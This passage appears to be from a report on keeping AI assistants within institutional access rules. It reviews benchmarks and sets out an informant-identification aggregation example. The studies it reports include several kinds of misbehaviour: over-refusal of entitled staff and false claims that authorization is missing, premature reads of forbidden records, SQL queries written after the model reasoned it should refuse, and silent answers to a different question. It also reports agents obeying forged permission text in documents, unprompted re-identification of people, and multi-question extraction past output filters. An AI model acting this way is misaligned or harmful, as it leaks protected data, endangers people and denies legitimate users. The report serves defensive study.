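| Configuration | Pairs passed | Unauthorized worlds: forbidden read only | Unauthorized worlds: harmful action | Authorized work completed | Authorized work refused or deferred |
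|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 59.8 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 66.8 | 31.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3 | 34.3 | 0.0 | 91.7 | 7.3 |
| GPT 6.2 Sol | 45.1 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 54.3 | 45.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3 | 34.0 | 1.5 | 59.0 | 39.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 12.0 | 26.0 | 35.9 | 63.1 | 32.2 |

Across the 11 configurations, the agents committed 1,115 violations in unauthorized worlds. Premature reads made up 78.3% of these, and about four in five of those reads came at the agent's first step. Another 12.4% were changes or disclosures made before the agent had enough evidence. The remaining 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that already had the evidence it needed.

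Neon's overall score of 78.3% depends on the mix of tasks, because 42 of the 100 restrict what the agent may read. Neon passed 94.8% of the other 58 tasks but only 10.3% of those 42. Whenever it read too early, it still refused the prohibited action afterwards. Its overall score would have been 92.7% if Zhao and Lin had ignored harm that consisted only of reading. They counted it because nobody can undo a read. The stricter count is right for an institution with a need-to-know rule, since that rule covers reading a record as well as passing it on.

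These results don't show whether the agents couldn't apply the rules or didn't think of them in time. Zhao and Lin tested this with 24 new tasks, which they fixed before running any model on them. Twelve restricted reading, and on those, four models had pass rates between 30.6% and 86.1% without help. They then added a checklist of about sixty words that included the policy's name and the conditions to confirm, but didn't indicate whether the conditions held. With the checklist, the models' pass rates were between 97.2% and 100%.

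So the models could apply a rule once someone had pointed it out. But the experiment was small, and across all 24 tasks only Doubao-Seed's gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each checklist was also specific to its task, so its writer had already worked out which conditions mattered, which the agents had failed to do. Zhao and Lin didn't test a general reminder to check authorization first.

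An institution could write such checklists for its most common requests. But if a condition is that precise, a programmer can often build it into the search tool, where the agent can't skip it.

### Refusing people who are entitled

The two GPT 6.2 configurations rarely read records too early, but they explicitly refused or deferred 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests. They often gave up too soon. In 66.0% of the failures on authorized work across all configurations, the agent never looked at the record that would have settled the question. For example, it might refuse to share a customer's details without finding the form in which the customer had consented. Staff who meet this many refusals will probably go back to searching by hand or press administrators to loosen the controls.

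*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark published in November, tests whether models refuse less often when they have better information about who is entitled to what. It contains 135 pairs of scenarios set in an imaginary consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but one fact about authority changes. In a third of the pairs, that fact is the user's own permissions. In another third, a document asks the agent to do something, and the fact that changes is whether its author is a verified colleague or an unverified outsider. In the rest, the document comes from a verified colleague, and the fact that changes is whether the permissions in force cover what it asks for. In April and May, the researchers tested ten models, most of which have since had successors.

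Without any information about authority, the models handled both the authorized and the unauthorized request correctly in 5.8% of pairs, and carried out both requests in 55.2%. The two requests in each pair looked identical, so a model could pass only by answering the same text in two different ways. The 5.8% figure is therefore a poor measure of the models' judgement, but the test does reflect how some real systems work. Siu and colleagues inspected four related open-source systems for running agents, including OpenClaw, and none of them passed the model a list of the user's permissions.

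The researchers then labelled each document with its author and whether the system had verified that author, and added a list of permissions. Joint success rose to 49%, almost entirely because the models refused 86% of unauthorized requests, up from 40%. They completed only 61–63% of authorized requests, with or without the extra information. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose completion rate rose from 31.9% to 60.0%.

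Siu and colleagues also calculated what would happen if software blocked every unauthorized action. Let *C* mean that the model completes the authorized request, and *B* that it doesn't carry out the unauthorized one. Then

P(joint success) = P(*C* and *B*) ≤ P(*C*)

Perfect blocking makes *B* certain, so joint success equals P(*C*), which was 63%.

Blocking can't raise the figure any further because it only affects what the model tries to do. Suppose the assistant tells the engineer that it can't discuss an incident report on the valve, although the engineer is allowed to read it. The permission software would have approved a request for the report, but the assistant never made one, and the software can't make the model write an answer. The institution can bypass the model, for instance by showing ordinary search results beside each answer so that the engineer can open the report directly.

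The researchers examined 500 failures on authorized requests. In 22% of them, the model refused because the material was sensitive, giving explanations such as "this is HR data" without mentioning whether the user had permission. In another 12%, it claimed that an authorization was missing, although the system had reported no such problem. Some failures resulted from the test's limit of five turns per run. Excluding runs that hit this limit, the models with full information still completed only 66.7% of authorized requests. The same pattern appeared in a smaller set of hospital scenarios.

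GPT-5.4 and three other models turned down 98–100% of unauthorized requests when they had full information, but completed only 33–61% of authorized ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but turned down only 32% of unauthorized ones. An institution with reliable permission checks may be better off with Grok 4.20 than with GPT-5.4, because software can stop a model from opening a forbidden file but can't make it complete a request it refuses. The same reasoning favours Neon over Astra in DeputyBench if the software can enforce the conditions on reading, but many of those conditions, such as whether a customer has consented, don't appear in any access-control list.

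Text in a document can also imitate the permission details in the context, because the model receives both as text. Software checks avoid this weakness. When Siu and colleagues put false author labels or permission grants inside documents, the models acted on them in 25 of 300 runs, though six of the ten models never did.

### Questions to a restricted database

Tests on databases can be more exact, because a program can check whether the user has permission for every column a query uses. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei and colleagues (2026) added job roles and permissions to three public collections of database questions, which gave 21,502 combinations of question and role. The model received the user's full permission list in its prompt and had to either write a query in SQL, the standard database language, or refuse.

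The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.6% of cases on Spider (the easiest collection), 10.5% on BIRD and 17.8% on LiveSQLBench, which has larger databases. It also wrongly refused in 4.5% of LiveSQLBench cases. Only about 24% of the cases there were permitted, so GPT-5 refused roughly a fifth of the questions it should have answered. On the same collection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules less often, in 13.3% of cases, but refused more than a third of the permitted questions.

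Some models that explain their reasoning concluded correctly that they should refuse, then wrote a query anyway. An administrator who checks only the reasoning would therefore miss some violations.

One possible remedy is to leave forbidden columns out of the database description. This helped several weaker models, but GPT-5-mini's violation rate on BIRD rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. Fei and colleagues count any query as a violation if the model should have refused, and most of GPT-5-mini's violations were queries that used only permitted columns. For example, a manager who asked for salaries by department might get a table of headcounts instead. This reveals no secret, but the manager may not notice that the assistant answered a different question.

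Fei and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on examples of permitted and forbidden questions. One of them, Llama3-SQLCoder-8B, had refused almost nothing before. Afterwards it refused 90.9% of the forbidden questions on the Spider benchmark, but the share of permitted questions it answered correctly fell from 60.5% to 45.2%. On BIRD, a benchmark it hadn't trained on, that share fell from 38.2% to 17.0%. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had biased the models towards refusal without teaching them to reason about permissions in general.

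Using a second model as a checker works better than relying on one model. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compared a single model that had to apply the policy while writing the query with a pair in which one model wrote the query and another checked it. With GPT-4o-mini in both positions and no worked examples in the prompt, the F1 score for refusals on BIRD rose from 0.70 with the single model to 0.85 with the pair. Checking is easier because the finished query shows exactly which tables and columns it uses. But every design did worse with long policies, and the pair's score fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones.

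In both studies, a program determined the correct answers by comparing the columns each question required with the permission list. The program is right by definition in these tests, so a language model can at best match it. This is a good reason to keep the final check in the database, as Fei and colleagues recommend. The model is still useful because a database can reject a query but can't find a permitted way to answer the question or explain the refusal to the user.

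### A model that screens requests

ARBITER (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) is the AI filter that had an F1 score of 0.89 in the comparison mentioned earlier, against 0.93 for the fixed filter. It is designed to let administrators describe roles in ordinary language instead of maintaining exact tags. One small language model checks the question against the user's role, writes the answer and then checks the answer too. Another model checks that the retrieved text supports the answer. The fixed filter compares the user's role with the tags on each document.

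The researchers had no real company archive to test, so they used 603 spell descriptions from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. A player's character class served as the job role, so a Wizard could ask about Fireball but not about Cure Wounds. The correct response to 261 of the 389 test questions was a refusal. A filter that refused everything would have had an F1 score of about 0.80, so the score of 0.89 is less impressive than it sounds.

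Lorenzo and colleagues also report precision and recall, which can be used to estimate how many mistakes each filter made. With Qwen2.5-14B, the best model for the purpose, ARBITER let through about two dozen of the 261 forbidden questions, while the fixed filter let through about five. Both wrongly blocked around a quarter of the permitted questions, so ARBITER was not noticeably more helpful despite leaking more often.

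ARBITER probably did better in the game than it would in an institution's archive. The rules of *Dungeons & Dragons* are public, so a model may have learned in training which spells a Wizard can cast, but it won't have learned which files a particular police force lets its analysts read. Public rules also put the fixed filter at a disadvantage, because the model behind it sometimes described a forbidden spell from memory after the filter had removed the document. This would rarely happen with an institution's private files.

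The best place for the AI filter varied between models. With Qwen2.5-14B, checking only the question caught 60% of forbidden requests, and checking only the answer caught 87%. With DeepSeek-r1, checking only the question caught 85%, and checking only the answer caught 44%. An institution that changes its model would have to test the filter again.

### Filters on the finished answer

An output filter can catch leaks that earlier checks weren't designed to stop, because it examines the final text before the user receives it. But it easily misses a secret that the model has rephrased. The filter that Liu and colleagues tested stopped verbatim copying, yet an attacker still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts, compared with 60.0% without the filter. The test used only 40 documents, so the difference could be due to chance.

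The number of questions mattered far more. With the guard on, the attacker recovered 3.3% of the facts after one question, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three. The attacker based each new question on the earlier replies, including any gaps the guard had left. A security team that asked only one question per document would have concluded that the guard worked.

Recovery was also higher for Wikipedia articles (62.7%) than for scientific papers (24.4%). That fits the suspicion that the model already knew some of the Wikipedia facts, although the papers may just have been harder to question. The lower figure may be the better guide for an archive of internal records.

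When Liu and colleagues added a permission filter that ran before the model read anything, recovery fell from 48.3% to 22.5%. The user was allowed to consult some of the documents but not quote them, so the model was right to use their facts, and the remaining 22.5% doesn't mean that the filter failed.

A more capable filter could compare the answer with the protected documents by meaning instead of wording. But the same fact often appears in several documents. The valve's location may be in both the security plan and a work order that the engineer can read. A filter that removed every fact in the security plan would remove the location even from an answer based entirely on the work order. To avoid this, the software would have to track which documents the model used for each statement.

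### Where the model's judgement might help

In the tests with an explicit permission list, ordinary software enforced the list at least as well as a model did. The argument for using a model's judgement applies to situations the list doesn't cover.

A permission filter has to treat an unlabelled document as either open or closed. Liu and colleagues simulated an archive with 12.5% of its labels missing. When the filter treated unlabelled documents as open, 12.5% of the forbidden documents reached the model, which copied passages from most or all of them. When the filter treated them as closed, no forbidden documents got through, and the quality of ordinary answers fell only slightly. It would fall much more in an archive where most documents have no label.

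A model can recognise a medical note or a witness's address without a label, but the clinic experiment showed that it can't tell from the text who may read them. The same problem led to the refusals over "HR data", where the model identified the material correctly but refused someone who was entitled to it. Unlabelled documents that look sensitive to a model should therefore stay out of the index until a person has decided who may read them.

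Another argument for relying on the model is that it might infer the purpose of a request from the whole conversation. An access-control list gives the same result whether an officer wants a woman's address to deliver a court summons or because she is the officer's former partner. But the officer writes that conversation and can invent a purpose. In 17 of the DeputyBench tasks, somebody uses a pretext, such as claiming authority over another customer's account, and the agent has to check the claim against stored records.

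The four strongest configurations avoided harm in 97–100% of unauthorized worlds when agents gathered enough evidence before acting. This is encouraging, but it excludes the runs in which agents gathered too little evidence. Neither DeputyBench nor SudoBench tests whether a model can detect an unstated motive, so that part of the argument is plausible but untested.

If a model looks for improper motives, it should do so after the permission check. It can then only withhold documents the user is already entitled to read, so its mistakes will be unnecessary refusals rather than leaks. SudoBench suggests there may be many such refusals, so the officer needs a person to appeal to.

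The hardest case is an exception that nobody foresaw. During a fire at night, a shift engineer who isn't on the access list may need the page of the security plan that shows which doors lock automatically. A model that works behind a permission check can't help, because it never receives the page. To let the model make the exception, the plant would have to give it the whole security plan all year and trust it to withhold the plan from everyone else. Given how often models misjudged authority in these tests, the risk of a leak outweighs the benefit in an emergency that may never happen.

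Zhao and Lin would require human approval in cases that the evidence doesn't settle. At the plant, the assistant could recognise that the question is urgent, identify the duty manager and draft the request. The manager could then give the engineer access to that one page for the night.

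## Harmless records that reveal something sensitive together

A permission check can protect the plant's security plan because the plan is a document with its own access list. But some sensitive facts aren't stated in any document, and a reader can work them out by combining several ordinary records. This problem is called aggregation. Checking each record separately doesn't prevent it, because each record is harmless by itself.

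### Three records and an informant

Suppose a detective inspector asks the assistant where a burglary suspect, Daniel Rowe, was on Tuesday afternoon. The assistant finds three records.

| Record | Contents | Why the inspector may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Case note | An officer called at Rowe's flat on Tuesday. Rowe's sister said he had a two o'clock appointment at the Millgate community centre. | The inspector runs the burglary case |
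| Room booking | Detective Sergeant Amin reserved a room at the Millgate community centre from two until three on Tuesday. | All staff can see room bookings |
| Expense entry | Amin claimed £50 in cash for Tuesday, marked "CHIS", the British police abbreviation for an informant. | Inspectors approve their station's expenses |

The note puts Rowe at the community centre at two o'clock, the booking puts Amin there at the same time, and the expense entry shows that Amin paid an informant that day. The inspector can now guess that Rowe is the informant.

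No two of these records would be enough to identify Rowe as the informant. The inspector would learn from the note and the booking only that Rowe may have met a police officer, perhaps as a witness. The booking and the expense entry suggest that Amin met an informant at the centre, but they don't show who it was. Only the booking connects the note to the expense entry.

The guess might be wrong, because Rowe could have gone to the centre for housing advice. But a false rumour that he is an informant could get him attacked as easily as a true one.

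The inspector wasn't looking for an informant. One search for Rowe's name might have returned only the case note, but an agent could go on to search for other events at the centre at two o'clock, find Amin's booking, and look up what else Amin did that day. The software checks the inspector's permission for each record and gets "permit" every time. The force has a rule against telling the inspector who its informants are, but the software checks only access to each document, not what the documents reveal together.

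Checking combinations would be a much bigger job. If a search returns 20 permitted records, the software makes 20 decisions. The same records form

20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs

20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples

and the clue to Rowe's identity was in a triple. An agent that brings 80 chunks into the context creates 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples. Nobody could review them all in advance either, because an archive of 50,000 chunks has about 1.25 billion pairs, and nearly all of them are harmless.

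### What designers of secret databases learned

Researchers met this problem decades ago in multilevel databases, which hold records at several security levels and show each user only those at or below the user's own. *Inference and Aggregation Issues In Secure Database Management Systems*, a report by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, distinguishes inference from aggregation. Inference is deducing more sensitive information from less sensitive data, as the inspector did. Aggregation arises when an institution decides that a collection needs more protection than any item in it. The report notes that this kind of leak can happen without anyone breaking through a security mechanism.

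Ashby and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of aggregation. In data association, the sensitive part is the link between different facts. An employee's name and a salary figure may each be harmless, but the link between them is private. In cardinal aggregation, the sensitivity comes from having many records of the same kind, such as the locations of all a country's missile silos.

Database designers can control many data associations because they know in advance which links to protect. For example, they can put names in one table and salaries in another, then restrict access to the table that connects them. Cardinal aggregation was harder to control, and the report described how to enforce limits on it effectively as a research issue.

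Many researchers simplified the problem by assuming that users would reason only from facts in the database. Ashby and colleagues objected that people also use common sense and their knowledge of the organisation. A language model can also draw on a good deal of common knowledge and can probably interpret "CHIS", so the force can't rely on the abbreviation to hide anything.

### Classifying a collection

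The US government allows officials to classify a collection even when every item in it is unclassified. NASA's version of the rule, *Compilation* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013), requires that the items together reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the normal standard for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the US Navy told its classifiers to consider using such a rule because of the large volume of data it stored and transmitted.

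Arvin Quist, a classification specialist, argued against classifying compilations of unclassified items in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, first published in 1992. An adversary can collect the same items and make the same compilation, so classifying it adds cost without keeping the secret. Quist preferred what some officials call the keystone principle, which requires that when classified information is divided into pieces, at least one piece stays classified so that nobody can reconstruct the whole from the unclassified ones.

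The keystone principle would protect Rowe. If the force let only the informant team and its own accountant read payments marked "CHIS", the inspector's search would return the note and the booking but not the expense entry. An ordinary permission filter would then be enough. This is probably the best defence when an institution can say exactly which secret it wants to protect and trace the records that lead to it. It is less reliable in an archive full of emails, where a parking receipt or a message about petty cash might provide the same information as the hidden entry.

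Quist also reasoned that because releasing one unclassified item does no damage to national security, releasing any number of them does none either. This argument is weak because it assumes that the damage from a collection is the sum of the damage from its items, which supporters of the rule deny. Quist limited the proposal to collections that a clerk could assemble, and thought a different rule should apply when the compiler adds expert judgement. An assistant that selects three records out of thousands and explains how they fit together has done more than a clerk's work.

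It can be hard to decide how many similar records make a collection sensitive. Quist discusses another specialist's hypothetical rule, under which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. The rule leaves it unclear how to treat a list of 23 locations, or 499. Real guidance sometimes used the phrase "substantially complete", which left the choice of number to ordinary classifiers who had no authority to make it. An institution that tells a model to withhold lists that are "too complete" leaves the same choice to the model.

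A 1959 bulletin from the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Quist quotes, gives a more exact answer. Officials should classify enough of the individual records that nobody can collect a revealing number of the others. If 100 of 500 silo locations would reveal too much, the government would have to classify at least 401 of them. Software can enforce a rule this clear, but the rule hides 401 records from people who might need one of them.

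### An argument that could hide almost anything

Lawyers call this idea the mosaic theory. FreeGovInfo's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"* reprints David Pozen's description of it as a basic precept of intelligence gathering: items of little or no use separately can become significant in combination. *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), which Pozen wrote as a law student, traces how US federal agencies used the theory to refuse the public's requests for records under the act. Agencies did so more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

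Pozen considered the mosaic theory "essentially valid" but said agencies had applied it in ways that were "unfalsifiable" and open to abuse. For example, an agency can refuse to release a canteen invoice because a foreign spy might combine it with other information. If a judge asks what information, the agency can reply that naming it would complete the mosaic. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. Jaffer (2010) similarly argues in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but that people in court usually offer it as an argument.

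Managers of an internal archive could misuse the theory in the same way. A department that dislikes scrutiny might keep its overtime records out of the assistant by claiming they "could reveal operational patterns", and nobody could disprove the claim. A reasonable safeguard is to make the department write down the specific combination of records it fears and show it to someone cleared to read them all. The force could do this for Rowe's three records in a few lines. If a department can't describe any such combination, its records should stay searchable.

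### Agents that identify people without being asked

Aggregation used to require a patient analyst, which limited how often it happened. In *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent given little more than a person's name and employer built a profile from public web pages in less than ten minutes for under $3. More than 90% of the facts in the profile were correct. An assistant in a police force would have better material, because police records already have names, dates and addresses attached.

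In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents will identify an anonymous person while doing an ordinary task. They wrote 60 pairs of small tables, one anonymous and the other with customer or staff identifiers. Each table had ten records, and exactly one person appeared in both. For example, an agent might receive anonymous product reviews and a list of customers' purchases, and be asked whether people who write reviews spend more. The user never asked it to identify a reviewer.

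Claude 4.5 still identified the shared person in 70–80% of cases, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 did so in 0–25%. When the user named a target and asked for that person's anonymous record, Claude succeeded in 95–100% of cases and GPT-5 in 65–95%. Both models date from 2025. Their successors are probably better at this kind of reasoning, but may also be more careful about it.

This experiment resembles an internal archive fairly closely. The user was entitled to see both tables, the agent needed no outside information, and the question was legitimate, as it was when the inspector asked about Rowe. The main difference is size. Each table had ten records, so an agent could compare every record in one with every record in the other, whereas in a real archive it would first have to find the right records.

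Ko and colleagues also repeated a famous attack on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. The agent received a few of one person's ratings, with some scores and dates altered, and had to identify that person among 1,000 anonymous users. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 53.3%, compared with 56.0–60.2% for an algorithm that specialists had built for the task. With eight ratings, all the methods scored above 97%. The small effort required matters more than GPT-5's higher accuracy, since the agents had only general instructions in ordinary language.

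In another test, a Gemini agent with web access identified 10 people from 40 anonymous search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. The researchers chose histories with distinctive places, jobs or interests, so this one-in-four rate is not typical. The test is more relevant to an agency that publishes "anonymised" case summaries than to one that keeps them internal.

A privacy warning in the system prompt sharply reduced identification. On ordinary tasks, Claude's average identification rate fell from 77% to 7%, while its task completion score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. But when the user asked about a named target, the warning cut Claude's completion score from 0.99 to 0.45, compared with a drop from 0.87 to 0.82 for GPT-5. Fraud teams routinely link accounts to people, so a police force that used the warning with Claude might protect its informants but make Claude much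 less useful to its fraud team.

### Searches that reveal private files

An assistant can also reveal a secret through its search queries. If it searches the public web as well as the archive, the company that runs the search engine receives queries that may contain clues from private files, even if it never sees the assistant's answers.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured whether an agent's search queries together reveal private information, using 1,001 tasks. Most of the tasks required the agent to alternate between invented company documents and web pages. In one example, the agent searches twice for the growth in online traffic at a shop called Lee's Market in 2020. It finds the figure, 15%, in a private file and then runs a web search containing "15%" to answer the next question. An observer who has all three queries can conclude that the shop's traffic grew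 by 15%, although no single query states it.

The researchers gave another model only the web queries, in order, and asked it to work out private facts. They counted a leak if that model got at least one fact fully or partly right. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 48.7% of tasks and leaked in 34.0%. Telling it to be careful reduced its leak rate to 25.5%. Training it purely to solve more tasks raised its success rate to 59.3% and its leak rate to 51.8%, partly because it searched more.

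Gurung and colleagues then trained the model with a penalty for queries that were revealing, either alone or combined with earlier ones. Leaks fell to 6.5%, and the model still solved 58.1% of the tasks. It made more web searches than the untrained model but put less information in each one, and the share of queries that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%.

The 6.5% leak rate depends on which model acts as the observer. On 100 of the tasks, the original observer found leaks in 7.3%, while a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, found them in 14.3%. However, the observer received all of one task's queries and no others, whereas a real search company would see them among many users' searches.

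This danger doesn't affect an archive assistant with no internet connection, such as Diablo Canyon's. It could affect Kent Police, whose Copilot Chat can read the public web as well as the witness statements that officers attach. An institution that needs web access can use software to remove names from a query before sending it. In the experiment, removing every named person, place and organisation, together with the special training, cut leaks to 1.1%, but the share of tasks solved fell to 52.6%.

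### Why the highest label can be too low

When Microsoft's Copilot creates a document from several sources, it gives the document the most restrictive sensitivity label among them. According to Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs*, this ensures that the output gets at least as much protection as its most sensitive input. Copilot in Word has followed this rule since early 2024. Kusenberg (2026) explains in *Copilot Created the Document* that Microsoft extended it on 1 July 2026 to files that Copilot generates from a conversation, which previously didn't inherit labels automatically.

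If the labels are numbers, with a higher number for more sensitive material, the rule is

label(output) = max(label(*s*₁), label(*s*₂), …, label(*s*ₙ))

This prevents a real failure, in which someone asks for a summary of a "Highly Confidential" file and gets an unlabelled document to forward. But a maximum can never be higher than the highest number that goes into it. Suppose the three records about Rowe are all at level 1 and the names of informants are at level 4. A report that combines the records gets

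max(1, 1, 1) = 1

and everyone with access to level 1 may read it.

The article *Copilot for Microsoft 365* illustrates a problem with Copilot's labels using two hospital files. One lists patients' ID numbers, names and rooms, and the hospital labels it C3. The other lists medical conditions by ID number without names, so it gets the less sensitive label C2. A document that combines them reveals who has which illness and should get the more sensitive label C4, but Copilot labels it C3. Because the document already has a label, the software doesn't prompt the user to choose a better one. A missing label might have been safer, since somebody could have noticed it.

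The article recommends auto-labelling, in which an administrator writes a rule that applies C4 to any file containing both personal identifiers and medical terms. Such a rule can raise the inherited label. It should work well for combinations that people can describe by type, such as names and diagnoses, which hospitals know are sensitive together. A rule for Rowe would be much harder to write, because raising the label on every document containing a name, a time and a community centre would affect much of the force's paperwork.

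Microsoft says Copilot doesn't recognise the labels on Teams meetings and chats, so a document that quotes a sensitive chat can't inherit the chat's label.

Sibo Liu's rule, which lets people read a mixed summary only if they may read every source, has the same limitation. The inspector may read all three records, so the rule would also let the inspector read the summary that identifies Rowe. Both rules apply existing restrictions to the summary, but this summary needs a new one.

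### Keeping the pieces apart

The simplest defence is to put finance records, room bookings and case notes in separate compartments and let the assistant search only one of them in each conversation. The agent that started with Rowe's case note could never reach Amin's booking. But the inspector could still ask a question in each of three conversations and connect the answers without help. Like separate indexes, compartments also lose useful results. A force could avoid most of that loss by separating only the informant team's records.

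#### Chinese walls

Some institutions need a rule that depends on what a person has already read. David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed one for financial firms in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). They grouped a firm's clients into conflict classes, with competing banks in one class and oil companies in another. An analyst may first open any client's files. After opening Bank A's files, the analyst can't open Bank B's but can still open those of one oil company.

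If *H*(*u*) is the set of files that user *u* has already read, then *u* may read a new file *d* only if every *h* in *H*(*u*) satisfies

client(*h*) = client(*d*) or class(*h*) ≠ class(*d*)

Brewer and Nash also restricted write access. Otherwise Bank A's analyst could copy the bank's figures into the oil company's folder, where Bank B's analyst might read them.

The police could treat case notes, bookings and expenses as three clients in one class, but then an inspector who had opened one case note could never open a room booking. A looser rule would allow any two of the three kinds and block the third. That would have protected Rowe, but it would be intolerable across the whole archive, because inspectors read case notes and approve expenses every week and so would be blocked from bookings. The rule might be acceptable if it covered only records that the informant team creates.

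Using an assistant makes it harder to decide which records count as read. Suppose an agent retrieves one of the informant team's expense entries while looking for something else, and leaves it out of the answer. If the software counts that entry as read, the inspector may lose access to a booking without ever having seen the entry. If the software doesn't count it, the text is still in the context, and the agent may reveal it when answering a later question. Counting everything that enters the context is safer, but then a careless agent can restrict which records the inspector may see.

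#### Limits over a series of questions

Software can also keep a history of each user's questions and check what the next answer would add to what the user has already learned. This is necessary if people can spread their questions out, as the attacker did in the test of the wording filter. Tracking history takes a lot of resources and fails when users work together, according to teaching material from the University of Waterloo. If each person may look up 20 of the 500 silo locations, 25 colleagues can collect them all.

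In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal tested whether models can use such a history sensibly. Several agents each held one harmless table, such as customers' names or their purchases, and an attacking agent questioned them in turn. By joining their answers, the attacker might learn that a named customer with no diagnosed heart condition was checking for one at home. The 119 scenarios included both sensitive and harmless questions, all of which required answers from more than one agent.

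The defending agents received progressively more help. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of sensitive questions on which the attacker failed, and the second is the percentage of harmless questions that succeeded.

| Help given to the defending agents | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
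| A list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| The list and past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| The same, plus an estimate of what the questioner now knows | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| The list and a shared history, with a veto for every agent | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

Without help, Qwen and Gemini didn't distinguish between sensitive and harmless questions. Qwen let 68.9% of each succeed. A history of past questions made little difference to either model but helped GPT-5 considerably. Asking agents to estimate what the questioner had already learned worked for all three, although Qwen and Gemini then blocked many more harmless questions. Sharing the history prevented most of this additional blocking.

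These figures are less encouraging than they look, because the agents in the last four rows had a list of the combinations to protect. Making that list is the hardest part of the work, and an institution that has one could often use it to restrict a key record instead. On the other hand, the attacker had a correct plan for collecting the pieces, which most employees wouldn't have. The experiment is closest to an institution where each department runs its own assistant. A force with one assistant for everything could more easily keep a full history of the inspector's questions, but that assistant could also combine the records by itself.

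### Reviewing the answer before release

A second model could read each answer and judge whether it reveals more than its sources do. This is one of the few checks that can catch a combination nobody predicted, because the secret may be stated in the answer, as when it calls Rowe an informant. The second model should also receive the source records. Otherwise it might pass an answer that lists the appointment, the booking and the payment and leaves the inspector to infer that Rowe is an informant.

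None of the three studies tested a reviewer of this kind, so the evidence is indirect. The GPT-5 results suggest that a capable model can recognise a dangerous combination when it has the history and a description of what to look for. The privacy warning results suggest that a model told to prevent identification may obstruct legitimate investigations. A reviewer that sees one answer at a time will also miss a secret that the inspector pieces together from several answers over a week.

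A person can make the final decision, but it has to be someone who already knows who the informants are or is allowed to know, such as a member of the informant team. The inspector can't do it, because reviewing the answer would reveal the secret. The reviewer can't read every answer. If staff ask 5,000 questions a day and the system flags the 2% of answers that combine the informant team's records with case notes, the reviewer gets 100 answers. At five minutes each, these take a little over eight hours, or one person's working day. Flagging 10% of answers would require five reviewers.

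The force must also decide what the inspector sees during the review. If the assistant delays only answers that concern real informants, the inspector can learn almost as much from a delay after a question about Rowe as from the answer itself. The force would have to delay some harmless answers as well, and use the same wording for every delay.

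## Technical documents that could help someone cause harm

Engineering archives contain secrets like the one about Daniel Rowe, a single fact that caused harm once the inspector guessed it. But much of the danger in these archives comes from what a reader could learn to do. Someone could have permission to open every manual in a power station and still not understand how the station works.

An assistant can supply much of that understanding. When the maintenance engineer asks about the slow valve, its history may be spread across decades of work orders, a supplier's manual and retired technicians' notes. The assistant finds the relevant passages, works out that three abbreviations refer to the same part, adds background that the manual's writer took for granted, and puts everything in a sensible order. Companies buy assistants for this help, which would be just as useful to someone who wanted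 to damage the plant.

AI companies call such help "uplift", meaning what a person can do with the model beyond what they could do without it. Uplift depends on the reader as well as the documents. An experienced engineer may learn almost nothing from a summary that would save a newcomer a year of study, so the number of secret facts in an answer is a poor measure of its danger. Checking an access list isn't enough to judge the danger either, because the user may be permitted to read every document, and the model adds background from its general knowledge, which no access list covers.

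Hiding the documents has a safety cost as well. Engineers write reports about what can go wrong so that their colleagues can prevent it.

### The same question from three people

Suppose three people at the plant ask the assistant, in identical words, which equipment would keep the plant shut longest if it failed, and why. The first is the maintenance engineer, who is deciding which spare parts to buy. The second is a contractor who has six weeks of access to service some pumps. The third is an employee with the same job and access as the engineer, who wants to do damage.

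| Person | Permission check | Model refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance engineer | Passes failure reports and parts lists for the whole plant | Any refusal is a mistake |
| Contractor | Passes only the pump folder, and nothing after six weeks | May be unnecessary, since the model sees only pump records |
| Employee acting in bad faith | Passes everything the engineer would get | As likely as for the engineer |

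The permission check works well against the contractor if an administrator has set the end date. It does not stop the bad-faith employee, who is authorized to have access.

The model can't separate the employee from the engineer either, because it receives the same question and the same chunks in both cases. So

P(refusal | bad faith) = P(refusal | good faith)

A model that refuses to answer this question for nine out of ten saboteurs will also refuse nine out of ten engineers. Most of the people it refuses will be engineers, because a plant has far more of them.

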